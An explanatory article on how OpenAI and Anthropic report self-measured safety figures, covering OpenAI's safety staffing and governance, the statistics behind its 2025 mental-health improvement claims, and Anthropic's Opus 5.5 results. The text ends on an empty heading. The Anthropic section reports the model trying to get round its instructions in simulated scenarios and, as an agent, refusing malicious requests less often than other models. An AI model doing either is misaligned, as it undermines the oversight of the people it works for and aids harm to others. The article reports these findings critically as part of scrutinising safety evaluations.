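# How frontier AI labs report safety figures to the press, and how far outsiders can check them

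## Who speaks about safety at an AI lab, and through which documents

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. Examples include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Staff at these companies test each model before its release and for as long as people use it. They examine how it responds to dangerous requests, to users in distress and to tasks in which it could cause harm on its own. The company publishes some of the results as figures, such as the share of harmful prompts that a model refused. These figures are self-reported, meaning that the company that sells the model measured them and decided to publish them.

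System cards and safety frameworks come up repeatedly. A developer publishes a system card (some companies prefer "model card") with a model or a small family of models to report its safety tests and safeguards. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. It applies to every model the company thinks might be dangerous enough to fall under it.

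### OpenAI's safety groups

Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, said at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that about 200 people work on safety at the company (The Verge, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). The safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations, the preparedness team works on the Preparedness Framework, and the alignment team helps train models to act in line with human values. A model policy team develops the Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and other teams carry out investigations. The count came from a board member of the company being sued, and The Verge printed no breakdown by team, so readers can't tell how many people produce the published figures.

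OpenAI's safety systems team matters most here, because it builds and measures the safeguards on released models and its head often speaks for the company on safety figures. It is older than the preparedness team. In a 2023 statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI listed Safety Systems among its existing work and announced Preparedness as a new team dedicated to catastrophic risk.

According to Mint's *Things to move fast*, OpenAI moved the first leader of its Preparedness team, Aleksander Madry of MIT, to work on AI reasoning, and other researchers left the team soon after. The company then advertised for a new Head of Preparedness, offering $550,000 plus equity. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked at Anthropic and before that at Google DeepMind.

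Newspaper readers can easily confuse Dylan Scandinaro's post with the job of leading safety systems. The Decoder's headline *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* could describe either job. Five months later, Engadget's headline *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* referred to a different man, Johannes Heidecke.

### The reorganisation of July 2026

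Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst. He became head of safety systems in 2024, when his predecessor, Lilian Weng, left to co-found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which summarised a Wired report. He also represented the company in public under that title, for example on the Singapore Conference on AI's contributor page *Johannes Heidecke* (2025).

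In July 2026 Heidecke told OpenAI staff that he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who went from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company before, became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that Glaese's post was new and that OpenAI was looking for a permanent successor to Heidecke.

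Chen gave two reasons. In the memo, which Wired saw, he wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, and that this made safety work harder to coordinate. In a statement to Wired, he added that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* explained, a safety team that joins at the end of development can still find problems, but by then the developers have made many of the choices that shaped the model.

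The same article raises the main objection. A separate safety team can act as a counterweight to colleagues whose job is to make a model faster and more capable. Once both groups answer to one executive, it becomes less clear who will push back when the safest decision would delay a product. Neither Chen's rationale nor the structural concern in Tom's Guide rests on a measured outcome. But the people who measure a model's safety now share a manager with people who build it. That doesn't make their published figures wrong, but it makes outside checks more valuable.

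OpenAI's record partly supports the objection. In 2024 the company dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on long-term control of very capable AI, after both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. According to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*, former safety employee Rosie Campbell testified in the Musk case that she left at the end of 2024 after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams. Early in 2026 the company also disbanded its Mission Alignment team. When asked about the dissolved Superalignment and AGI readiness teams, Kolter said that other teams were doing some of their research.

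Individual departures also came in quick succession. Besides Heidecke, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Joshua Achiam, formerly head of Mission Alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. Andrea Vallone, who helped shape how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis, had announced her exit in late 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*. Tom's Guide warned against reading a common motive into the exits. They do make it harder to trace an old figure, since the executive who quoted it may no longer be there to explain it.

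### Who decides on a release

The head of a safety team does not release a model alone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts from three areas of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines two thresholds for each area. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well.

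OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" narrowly, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Many of the harms that reporters ask about, such as a chatbot's effect on a suicidal user, therefore fall outside its thresholds, and OpenAI handles them through other policies. The teams' responsibilities are not divided as neatly as the framework suggests. Mint reported that the advertised Head of Preparedness job covered mental health risks as well as cybersecurity.

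Staff first run automated tests on the model, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores count as a warning. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group weighs all the evidence, not just the test scores, to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for a deeper study, for instance by human experts who try to get dangerous help from the model.

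For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also compile a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, request more tests, or propose stricter conditions. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Kolter as its chair and three other members: Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Along with the full board, the committee has the authority to delay a launch until the company has addressed safety concerns. It has contact with the safety and security teams, but company leaders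 brief it on the evaluations for major releases, so it depends heavily on people who want to release a model for its view of that model.

The July 2026 merger appears to change who manages the people who gather the evidence for this procedure. Neither Engadget nor PYMNTS mentioned any change to the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. However, the rules themselves may change. In August 2026, OpenAI said it wanted to develop the framework further, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

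OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy that exists mainly for regulators, sets out how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sets a far lower bar for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and adds manipulation and loss of human control to the list of risks. The heads of safety systems and of preparedness are among the officers who may propose changes to it. OpenAI commits to presenting material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to publishing them, with reasons, within 30 days.

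Posts at the other companies do not correspond exactly to these. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, Google DeepMind's framework relies on internal safety councils, and Meta and xAI have their own frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists plans for internal and external oversight among the features that such policies share, but stresses that each policy is different.

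### The channels, from most to least detailed

A safety figure can reach the public in at least seven ways. The table lists them roughly by how much detail they usually carry.

| Channel | Who writes it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Safety and research staff, under the company's name | The method as described, and consistency with earlier cards; repeating a test also takes the prompts and the scoring rules |
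| Framework report | Staff who prepare the evidence for a release decision | Only the parts that the company publishes |
| Evaluations web page | Safety staff and web editors | The current figures; older ones only if someone saved a copy |
| Blog post | Researchers and communications staff | Claims that the post ties to a card or a paper |
| Briefing or interview | An executive speaks and a journalist selects | Whether the quoted number matches a published one |
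| Emailed statement | The press office, sometimes in an executive's name | The wording, as far as the journalist prints it |
| Social media post | An executive or the company's account | The wording and the date |

System cards come first because they describe tests as well as results. OpenAI pointed to the cards for GPT-4o and o1-preview, which cover the work of outside testers, evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, and the safeguards the company added. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability results in each tracked area, and its reasons for going ahead. It may redact or summarise any of this, for example to protect intellectual property, and outsiders cannot tell how much a summary leaves out.

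The term "framework report" covers the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, which staff write for the Safety Advisory Group, and the Safety and Security Model Report, which OpenAI prepares under its *Frontier Governance Framework*. These reports may well contain more than the system card, but they rank below it here because the public usually sees only what the company chooses to release from them, often in the card itself.

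OpenAI's news page *Safety* lists material with test results alongside posts that are closer to announcements. The page is on OpenAI's main site, while system cards and their updates are on a separate Deployment Safety site. In early November 2026, two of the page's nine newest entries, an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card and an update on two other models, linked to the Deployment Safety site. The other seven linked to ordinary posts, on subjects from the Model Spec to a cybersecurity product.

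Labs can announce important safety findings in blog posts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to the post, this means that with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The post gives readers the company's conclusion and its explanation, but they would need the tests to judge whether the conclusion is right.

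Interviews and statements depend on what a journalist asks and prints. The public learned of the July reorganisation, for example, from a memo that Wired had seen and a short statement from Chen. Other outlets then repeated Wired, so their articles do not count as separate confirmations. The same is true when ten outlets carry a safety percentage that an executive mentioned once.

Social media posts leave the least room to explain methods. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced Scandinaro's appointment on X, he wrote that the company would soon work with "extremely powerful models" and that he would sleep better that night, according to Mint. Readers can verify that he wrote this, but the post gives them no way to check how well prepared the company was.

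### Terms for the measurements themselves

An offline evaluation tests a model on a fixed set of prompts, outside real use. Staff collect or write the prompts, run the model on them and count the answers that meet a standard. Production traffic means the conversations that real users have with a deployed model. A percentage from one does not apply to the other. Suppose testers pick 100 hard prompts and a model answers 5 of them badly. The failure rate on the test is 5%, but the rate among users depends on how often they send such prompts, and it could be far lower. Figures from real use can also measure something other than the quality of the model's answers. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million users a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, as Gizmodo reported. That estimate counts people at risk and does not measure how well the model answered them.

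Many tests produce more answers than people can read, so companies use automated graders, which are language models that score another model's answers against a written policy. The score therefore depends on the policy as well as on the model being tested. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 and acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. If a grader scored answers against the Model Spec, its September and November scores could differ even though the model had not changed.

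The last distinction is between first-party testing, which the developer's own staff run, and third-party testing, which an outside body runs. OpenAI keeps discretion over whether to involve third parties. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it will work with them if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then "when available and feasible". The *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

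An access evaluator is an outside body that tests a model or reviews records using access granted by the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, named four for a pilot scheme: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Independent verification is a stricter standard, which requires a check by people the company does not employ and cannot stop from publishing. Whether an access evaluator meets it depends largely on the terms of access, especially who settles disputes and who decides whether and when the findings are published.

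## The companies' own measurements: how a safety percentage is made

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT had cut answers that "fall short of our desired behavior" in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. It made the claim in a blog post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and published a three-page technical supplement, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the same day. All the figures in both documents are self-reported.

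The update had reached users on 3 October, when it replaced the 15 August version of GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI meant it to improve answers in three areas: mental health, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance. In OpenAI's usage, mental health covers signs of psychosis or mania and milder signals such as isolated delusions. Emotional reliance means an attachment to the chatbot at the expense of other people, the user's obligations or the user's well-being.

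For each area, OpenAI staff wrote what the company calls a taxonomy, a guide to what these conversations look like and what counts as a good or bad answer. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then used the guides both to train the new model and to measure how well it had learned.

### Four instruments and two baselines

The 65% to 80% reduction comes from production traffic. OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT's answers failed to comply fully with the guides before and after the update. Compared with the August version of GPT-5, the rate fell by 65% for both mental health and self-harm and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI gives no sample size and does not explain who or what judged the answers. It attributes the self-harm drop to "additional safeguards" as well as the improved model, and it had also begun to send sensitive conversations from other models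 to safer ones. The self-harm figure therefore describes the whole product, and readers can't tell how much of the drop came from the new model.

OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate answers to difficult conversations. Here the baseline was GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians found 39% fewer undesired answers for mental health (n=677), 52% fewer for self-harm and suicide (n=630) and 42% fewer for emotional reliance (n=507). The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, which matches OpenAI's statement that the experts reviewed more than 1,800 model responses, so n most likely counts answers rather than clinicians or conversations. Not all of the "more than 170" experts in the announcement rated answers; some wrote model answers or gave general advice.

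For a third measurement, an automated grader scored answers to more than 1,000 hard prompts in each area. This offline evaluation again compared the October version of GPT-5 with the August version. Compliance rose from 27% to 92% for mental health, from 77% to 91% for self-harm and suicide, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

Finally, OpenAI tested long conversations, which it had already described as particularly hard. Staff built a new test set from real-world scenarios, choosing those in which a model was more likely to fail. The latest models kept "over 95% reliability". The text of the post doesn't define reliability or give the number and length of the conversations. If 95% of individual answers were safe and failures struck at random, only about 8% of 50-answer conversations would be free of failures. If the figure instead meant that 95% of whole conversations were free of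 failures, the model would be far safer.

| Area | Cut in non-compliant answers, production traffic, against August GPT-5 | Cut in undesired answers, clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | Automated compliance score on hard prompts, August to October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

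The columns in a row don't necessarily confirm one another, because the clinicians judged a different sample of conversations from the one behind the production estimate and may have applied a stricter standard. If the two measured the same thing, then in mental health GPT-4o would have failed about 1.6 times as often as the new model (1 ÷ 0.61), and the August version of GPT-5 about 2.9 times as often (1 ÷ 0.35). The August version would therefore have failed roughly 1.7 times as often as the older model it succeeded. For emotional reliance, the same reasoning gives 2.9 times as often. OpenAI makes no such claim, and its figures neither prove it nor rule it out. To settle this, OpenAI would have to put GPT-4o and both versions of GPT-5 through the same test and publish all three failure rates.

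### Relative and absolute changes

The addendum gives the automated mental health score to one more decimal place, at 27.3% for the August version and 92.6% for the October version. That change can be described correctly in several ways. The score rose by 65.3 percentage points. It more than tripled, an increase of 239%. Failures fell by about 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%.

Of these, only the cut in failures is the same kind of number as the production estimate, which is 65% for mental health. (The resemblance between 65.3 points and 65% is a coincidence.) The two measurements also disagree in the other areas, and the difference varies too much to convert a test score into an estimate from real use at a fixed rate. For emotional reliance, failures fell by about 95% on the hard prompts and 80% in production. For self-harm, the test score rose from 77% to 91%, which is a 61% cut in failures, slightly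 less than the 65% in production.

A relative reduction also gives little indication of how common bad answers are. A 65% cut could lower the failure rate from 20% to 7%, preventing 13 bad answers in every hundred, or from 1% to 0.35%, preventing fewer than one. OpenAI published the reduction in bad answers in production traffic but not the rate before or after. Without those rates, journalists can easily infer a wrong one, as heise online's *ChatGPT* did when it took the 65% to 80% figure to mean that more than 20% of answers still fell short.

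OpenAI's follow-up seven months later, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes an update that helps the model notice risks that emerge gradually, partly through short notes on a user's earlier conversations. In tests with long single conversations, "safe-response performance" improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests that spanned several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The post doesn't give starting rates or test-set sizes, which makes these figures harder to interpret than the earlier ones.

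If a 50% improvement means that the number of safe answers rose by half, the earlier rate can't have been above about 67%, because 1.5 times 67% is about 100%. The system would then have missed the intended response in at least a third of those test conversations before the update. If it means that half the failures disappeared, the earlier rate could have been almost anything. Either way, the 50% isn't comparable with the 65% from October 2025, because OpenAI had switched from counting bad answers to counting good ones.

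OpenAI did give a count for one check, which covered more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. These averages can't show how many notes contained a serious error, which would matter to a user wrongly recorded as dangerous.

### Why the test prompts are hard

In both documents, OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests, such as the August version's 72.7% for mental health, do not represent average production traffic. This is because staff looked for prompts that were likely to produce bad answers and built the test sets around cases that existing models did not yet handle well.

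Hard prompts are useful because they leave room to measure progress. If a model passes 99.9% of a test, its successor has almost no room to show an improvement, and the staff learn little about where to work next. But the score on a hard test depends on how hard the staff made it, and they could have produced a starting score of 10% or 60% by choosing different prompts.

A made-up example shows how a 90% cut in failures on hard prompts could coexist with a much smaller cut in real use. Suppose 1% of sensitive conversations are as hard as the test prompts, and the old model fails 72.7% of those and 2% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about 2.7%. The new model fails 7.4% of the hard conversations and 1% of the rest, so its overall rate is about 1.1%, a 61% reduction. The overall reduction is smaller because most of the old model's failures were in the easier conversations, which are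 far more common, and the new model only halved the failure rate there.

The choice of prompts probably favours the newer model too. OpenAI ran the August version retrospectively on the new mental health and emotional reliance tests, so both versions were tested on the same prompts. But those prompts were built around the failures of existing models, so they might rarely trigger any new problems in the October version.

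A deeper problem is that OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to judge it. A model that has learned to follow a written standard will do well when a grader applies that standard, even if the standard contains a mistake. OpenAI did have outside mental health experts review its definitions, which lowers the risk of a crude mistake. But it does not report whether it kept the test prompts out of training, or how often the automated grader agreed with the clinicians. Without those facts, the 92% shows that the model learned what OpenAI wanted it to learn, but not that a clinician would approve of 92% of its answers.

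### Counting rare conversations

Besides grading answers, OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of risk. It estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The matching shares of messages are 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.03%.

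The suicide figures use two definitions. The share of users counts only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit indicators and thoughts of suicide without a plan. So readers can't divide one by the other to work out how many such messages an affected user sends. They can't add up the three areas either, because some users appear in more than one. The share of users with at least one kind of risk is between 0.15%, if the groups overlap completely, and 0.37%, if they don't overlap at all.

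The percentage also depends on the detector, the system that picks out these conversations. In a footnote, OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision (how many of the flagged conversations are truly unsafe) and recall (how many of the unsafe conversations are flagged). The company accepts some false alarms to find enough real cases. When a condition is rare, even a small rate of false alarms has a large effect on the percentage.

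OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, so the values in this example are assumptions. Suppose that 700 of a million users (0.07%) truly show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of them flags 630 and misses 70. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, it adds about 999 false alarms. In total, it flags 1,629 people, or about 0.16% of users. Only about 39% of those flagged are true cases, and the total is more than twice the true number.

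| Assumed false-alarm rate | True cases flagged, per million users | False alarms | Share of users flagged | True cases among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 630 | 999 | 0.16% | 39% |
| 0.05% | 630 | 500 | 0.11% | 56% |
| 0.01% | 630 | 100 | 0.07% | 86% |

Analysts who know a detector's error rates can correct for them. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and divide the result by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the first row of the table, this recovers the true 0.07%. But a small error in the false-alarm rate can distort the result. If the analysts took the rate to be 0.12% instead of 0.1%, they would estimate a prevalence of about 0.05%, almost a third too low.

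It is unclear whether OpenAI's 0.07% is a raw count or a corrected one. If it is raw, the detector's false-alarm rate must be below about 0.07%, because false alarms alone would otherwise push the count higher. If OpenAI corrected it, the result depends on error rates that outsiders haven't seen. OpenAI acknowledged the weakness in general terms, calling the estimates its current best and saying that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the reported numbers. It warned that the estimates "may change materially" as its guides, methods and users' behaviour change. It also described detecting conversations about self-harm as an ongoing area of research.

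The detector's errors may also affect the 65% to 80% improvement, because OpenAI can only judge answers in the sensitive conversations it has found. If many of those are false alarms, much of the improvement could concern people who were never in danger. Missed cases are a bigger worry. A detector is most likely to miss a user who only hints at suicide, and the chatbot may well miss the same hint and answer badly. Some of the worst answers could therefore be in conversations that the estimate leaves out. Outsiders can't tell from the published figures how often that happens.

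### When clinicians disagree

Human judgement can serve as a check on these figures, but experts disagree with each other, and OpenAI deserves credit for reporting how often. When its clinicians rated the same answer as desirable or undesirable, they agreed in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability.

Those percentages make the ratings look more dependable than they are, since two people who guess will often agree too. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

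kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agreed no more often than they would by chance. If two clinicians each call half the answers undesirable, they will agree by chance 50% of the time. An observed agreement of 71% to 77% then gives a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If each calls only 20% of the answers undesirable, chance agreement rises to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the same observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI reports neither a kappa nor the share of answers the clinicians rejected, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

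Random rating errors make two models look more alike, so disagreement among clinicians does not necessarily make the new model look better. Suppose that GPT-4o truly gives undesired answers 40% of the time and the new model 10%, a cut of 75%, and that each clinician misjudges about 15% of answers at random, so that they agree about 75% of the time. The clinicians would then record rates of roughly 43% and 22%, an apparent cut of only 49%. This may partly explain why the clinicians' figures are lower than the production estimates, though the different baseline could explain the gap just as well.

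The samples are also small enough that chance could have affected the results. If the 677 mental health answers were split equally between the two models and clinicians rejected 40% of GPT-4o's, a standard 95% interval around the 39% reduction would run from about 23% to 51%. That range includes the 42% reduction for emotional reliance and almost reaches the 52% for self-harm, so these figures are weak evidence that the update helped more in one area than in another.

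Knowing which model had written an answer could also have influenced the clinicians' ratings, and the post doesn't mention whether they could see this. They came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists recruited by OpenAI, some of whom also wrote ideal answers for the company. Their professional judgement adds to the automated score, but the exercise isn't independent verification because OpenAI organised it and published the results.

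### The blog post and the addendum

Most readers checking the post would turn to the addendum, which is more technical and covers more ground. The automated scores for mental health and emotional reliance are the same in both documents, except that the post drops the decimals from the percentages, so 0.926 in the addendum appears as 92% in the post, and 0.976 as 97%.

The post and the addendum, however, describe these figures differently. In the post, they are the shares of answers "compliant with our desired behavior". In the addendum, the metric is called "not_unsafe", which OpenAI defines as the share of answers that contained nothing its policies disallow. That is a less demanding standard, because a cold or useless reply to a frightened user could contain nothing forbidden and still be far from what a clinician would want. OpenAI's policies in these areas may require so much that the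 two descriptions mean the same thing, but neither document explains how they relate.

The self-harm figures in the post don't match those in the addendum. According to the post, compliance rose from 77% to 91%. The addendum has two rows on self-harm. Compliance rose from 87.4% to 93.3% in the row on users' intent, and from 80.5% to 89.0% in the row on requests for instructions. The average of the two rows doesn't match the post either, since it starts at 84%. Failures fell by 61% in the post but by only 44% to 47% in the addendum's rows. The post may well draw on another set of prompts, but OpenAI doesn't identify it, so readers can't trace this number from one document to the other.

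The addendum also contains results that the post leaves out. Of its 25 pairs of scores, 19 improved, one stayed the same and five got worse:

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism, text (higher is better) | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Illicit requests with images (higher is better) | 0.990 | 0.986 |
| Attack planning with images (higher is better) | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| SimpleQA accuracy (higher is better) | 0.46 | 0.44 |
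| SimpleQA hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Some of these declines are probably due to chance. If the extremism test had 1,000 prompts, a drop of 0.8 points would be well within random variation. The drop in attack planning could come from a single bad answer if that test had 200 prompts. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts either test had.

The rise in the hallucination rate is harder to dismiss as chance. SimpleQA is a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, and a hallucination here is presumably a confident wrong answer. If both versions answered every question, the three-point rise is more than twice the typical random error. This suggests that the update that made ChatGPT safer in emotional conversations came with a slight loss of factual reliability, although the addendum gives no reason for the change.

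OpenAI left the SimpleQA number out of the post because the post is about distress and SimpleQA is about facts. It didn't hide the number, since the post ends with a link to the addendum. But someone who reads only the post will learn only of improvements, and most people who quote safety figures will read the post.

### Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, a model that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Punto Informatico's *Claude Opus 5.5 non attaccherà nessuna azienda* reports that Anthropic tested the model in about 2,000 scenarios and found that it tried to get round its instructions 85% less often than Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the company's automated behavioural audit as thousands of simulated scenarios and acknowledges that its alignment testing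 "still has limits".

An 85% cut in a test of 2,000 scenarios could be based on many failures or only a few. If Opus 5 had tried to get round its instructions in 200 scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 30, a 95% interval for the cut would run from about 78% to 90%. If the numbers were 20 and 3, the cut would still be 85%, but the interval would run from about 50% to 96%. Readers therefore need the number of failures as well as the size of the test.

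These scenarios measure misbehaviour by the model itself. For answers to harmful requests, Anthropic uses a "harmless response rate", the share of rule-breaking prompts that the model answers without causing harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports in its executive summary that this rate was slightly lower than Opus 5's in single-message tests, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Results on mental health were comparable. When Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without Anthropic's extra production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested.

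Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card reports several declines in its first two pages, while OpenAI's post had none. It is fairer, though, to compare OpenAI's post with Anthropic's announcement, which also leads with the gains.

The two companies also express improvements differently. In 2025, Anthropic reported that the harmless response rate had risen from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 to 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, and called the improvement slight. The failure rate had fallen from 2.73% to 1.24%, a cut of about 55%. OpenAI's post highlighted relative reductions of this kind. Readers can calculate the relative change from the two absolute rates Anthropic gave, but they can't calculate absolute rates from a relative change alone.

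Test conditions also complicate Anthropic's figures. A company can place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before everything a user writes. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt to get a clearer view of the underlying model. It reported that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat site, than with no system prompt. The published rate may therefore understate how safe the chat site is.

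The rate without a system prompt may be closer to what people get when they use the same model through another company's software. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gave worse answers in some respects than before to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, and it largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. An outside developer who builds a product on either model with a different system prompt would not automatically get that fix.

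### From percentages to people

Most readers want to know how many people in danger receive a bad answer. For suicide, OpenAI's release provides part of the calculation. About 0.05% of messages, or 500,000 in every billion, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If 10% of the replies to these messages fell short of the guides before the update, a 65% cut reduces the number of bad replies from 50,000 to 17,500. If only 1% fell short, the number falls from 5,000 to 1,750. The published figures are compatible with either result, and with many others. An absolute failure rate from production traffic, with a margin of error, would narrow the range more than additional figures for relative reductions.

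The release gives fair grounds for believing that ChatGPT followed OpenAI's guides more often after the update. The production estimates, the clinicians' ratings and the automated scores all improved in all three areas, and the detector, the raters and the hard prompts have different weaknesses. Without any real improvement, several unrelated errors in the same direction would be needed to produce that pattern. The evidence for the size of the improvement is much weaker, and OpenAI cautioned that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

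None of these measurements tracked how users fared afterward. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of the system card for a later OpenAI model, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company's mental health and self-harm scores record only whether an answer broke a policy. He cares most about whether the answer helped or harmed the person. His objection applies to the October figures too. To answer it, researchers would need to find out what happened to people after the conversation ended, which a grader can't determine from the transcript alone.

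## What executives tell journalists, and how the numbers change on the way

In Wired's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "hopefully a lot more people" in a mental health crisis might get professional help, or get it earlier. OpenAI published no evidence that this happened. Its October 2025 figures show that clinicians judged fewer of the new model's answers undesirable, but not whether people were better off after talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people to crisis helplines, but neither its blog post nor the addendum gives the number who called one.

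Wired distinguished the hope from the result, noting that OpenAI had designed its own benchmarks and that good ratings from doctors can't show whether users will seek help faster or change their behaviour. It still judged that OpenAI appeared to have made ChatGPT safer. Landymore's Futurism article, *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering*, repeated both Heidecke's quotation and Wired's point about the benchmarks.

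Heidecke also told Wired that OpenAI now sees "much less of this gradual decline in reliability" as conversations get longer. Wired printed this after a passage on people who talk to ChatGPT for hours, often late at night, and become delusional. OpenAI's post backs the claim with the 95% reliability figure and a chart in which the October model's safety holds up better as conversations go on. But both appear under self-harm and suicide, and the chart covers only conversations in which the user asks for instructions. Someone whose delusions grow over an evening may never ask for anything forbidden, so a model could do well in that test and still go along with the delusions. The published evidence supports Heidecke's claim for long conversations about self-harm and suicide, but not for the kind Wired described.

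OpenAI told Wired in the interview that it can consider a user's whole chat history when looking for signs of distress, a detail missing from the written documents. For instance, if someone who has never discussed science suddenly claims a Nobel-worthy discovery, that could point to a delusion. A detector that compares users with their own past could catch cases that no single message reveals. However, OpenAI said only that it can do this, and it is unclear whether the published estimate of 0.07% for psychosis and mania relied on it.

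In Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Heidecke talked mainly about plans. OpenAI was exploring ways to connect users with mental health professionals, or to let them message an emergency contact or call a hotline at the press of a button. He also wanted future models to make better use of what they remember from past conversations. No measurement could support or contradict these statements when he made them, but readers can now compare the last one with the safety notes on earlier conversations that OpenAI introduced in 2026, which do roughly what he described.

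OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed in 71% to 77% of cases, and Platformer wrote that they disagreed as much as 29% of the time. Both are correct, but a reader who sees only OpenAI's version will probably trust the ratings more than one who sees only Platformer's.

### From percentages to millions of people

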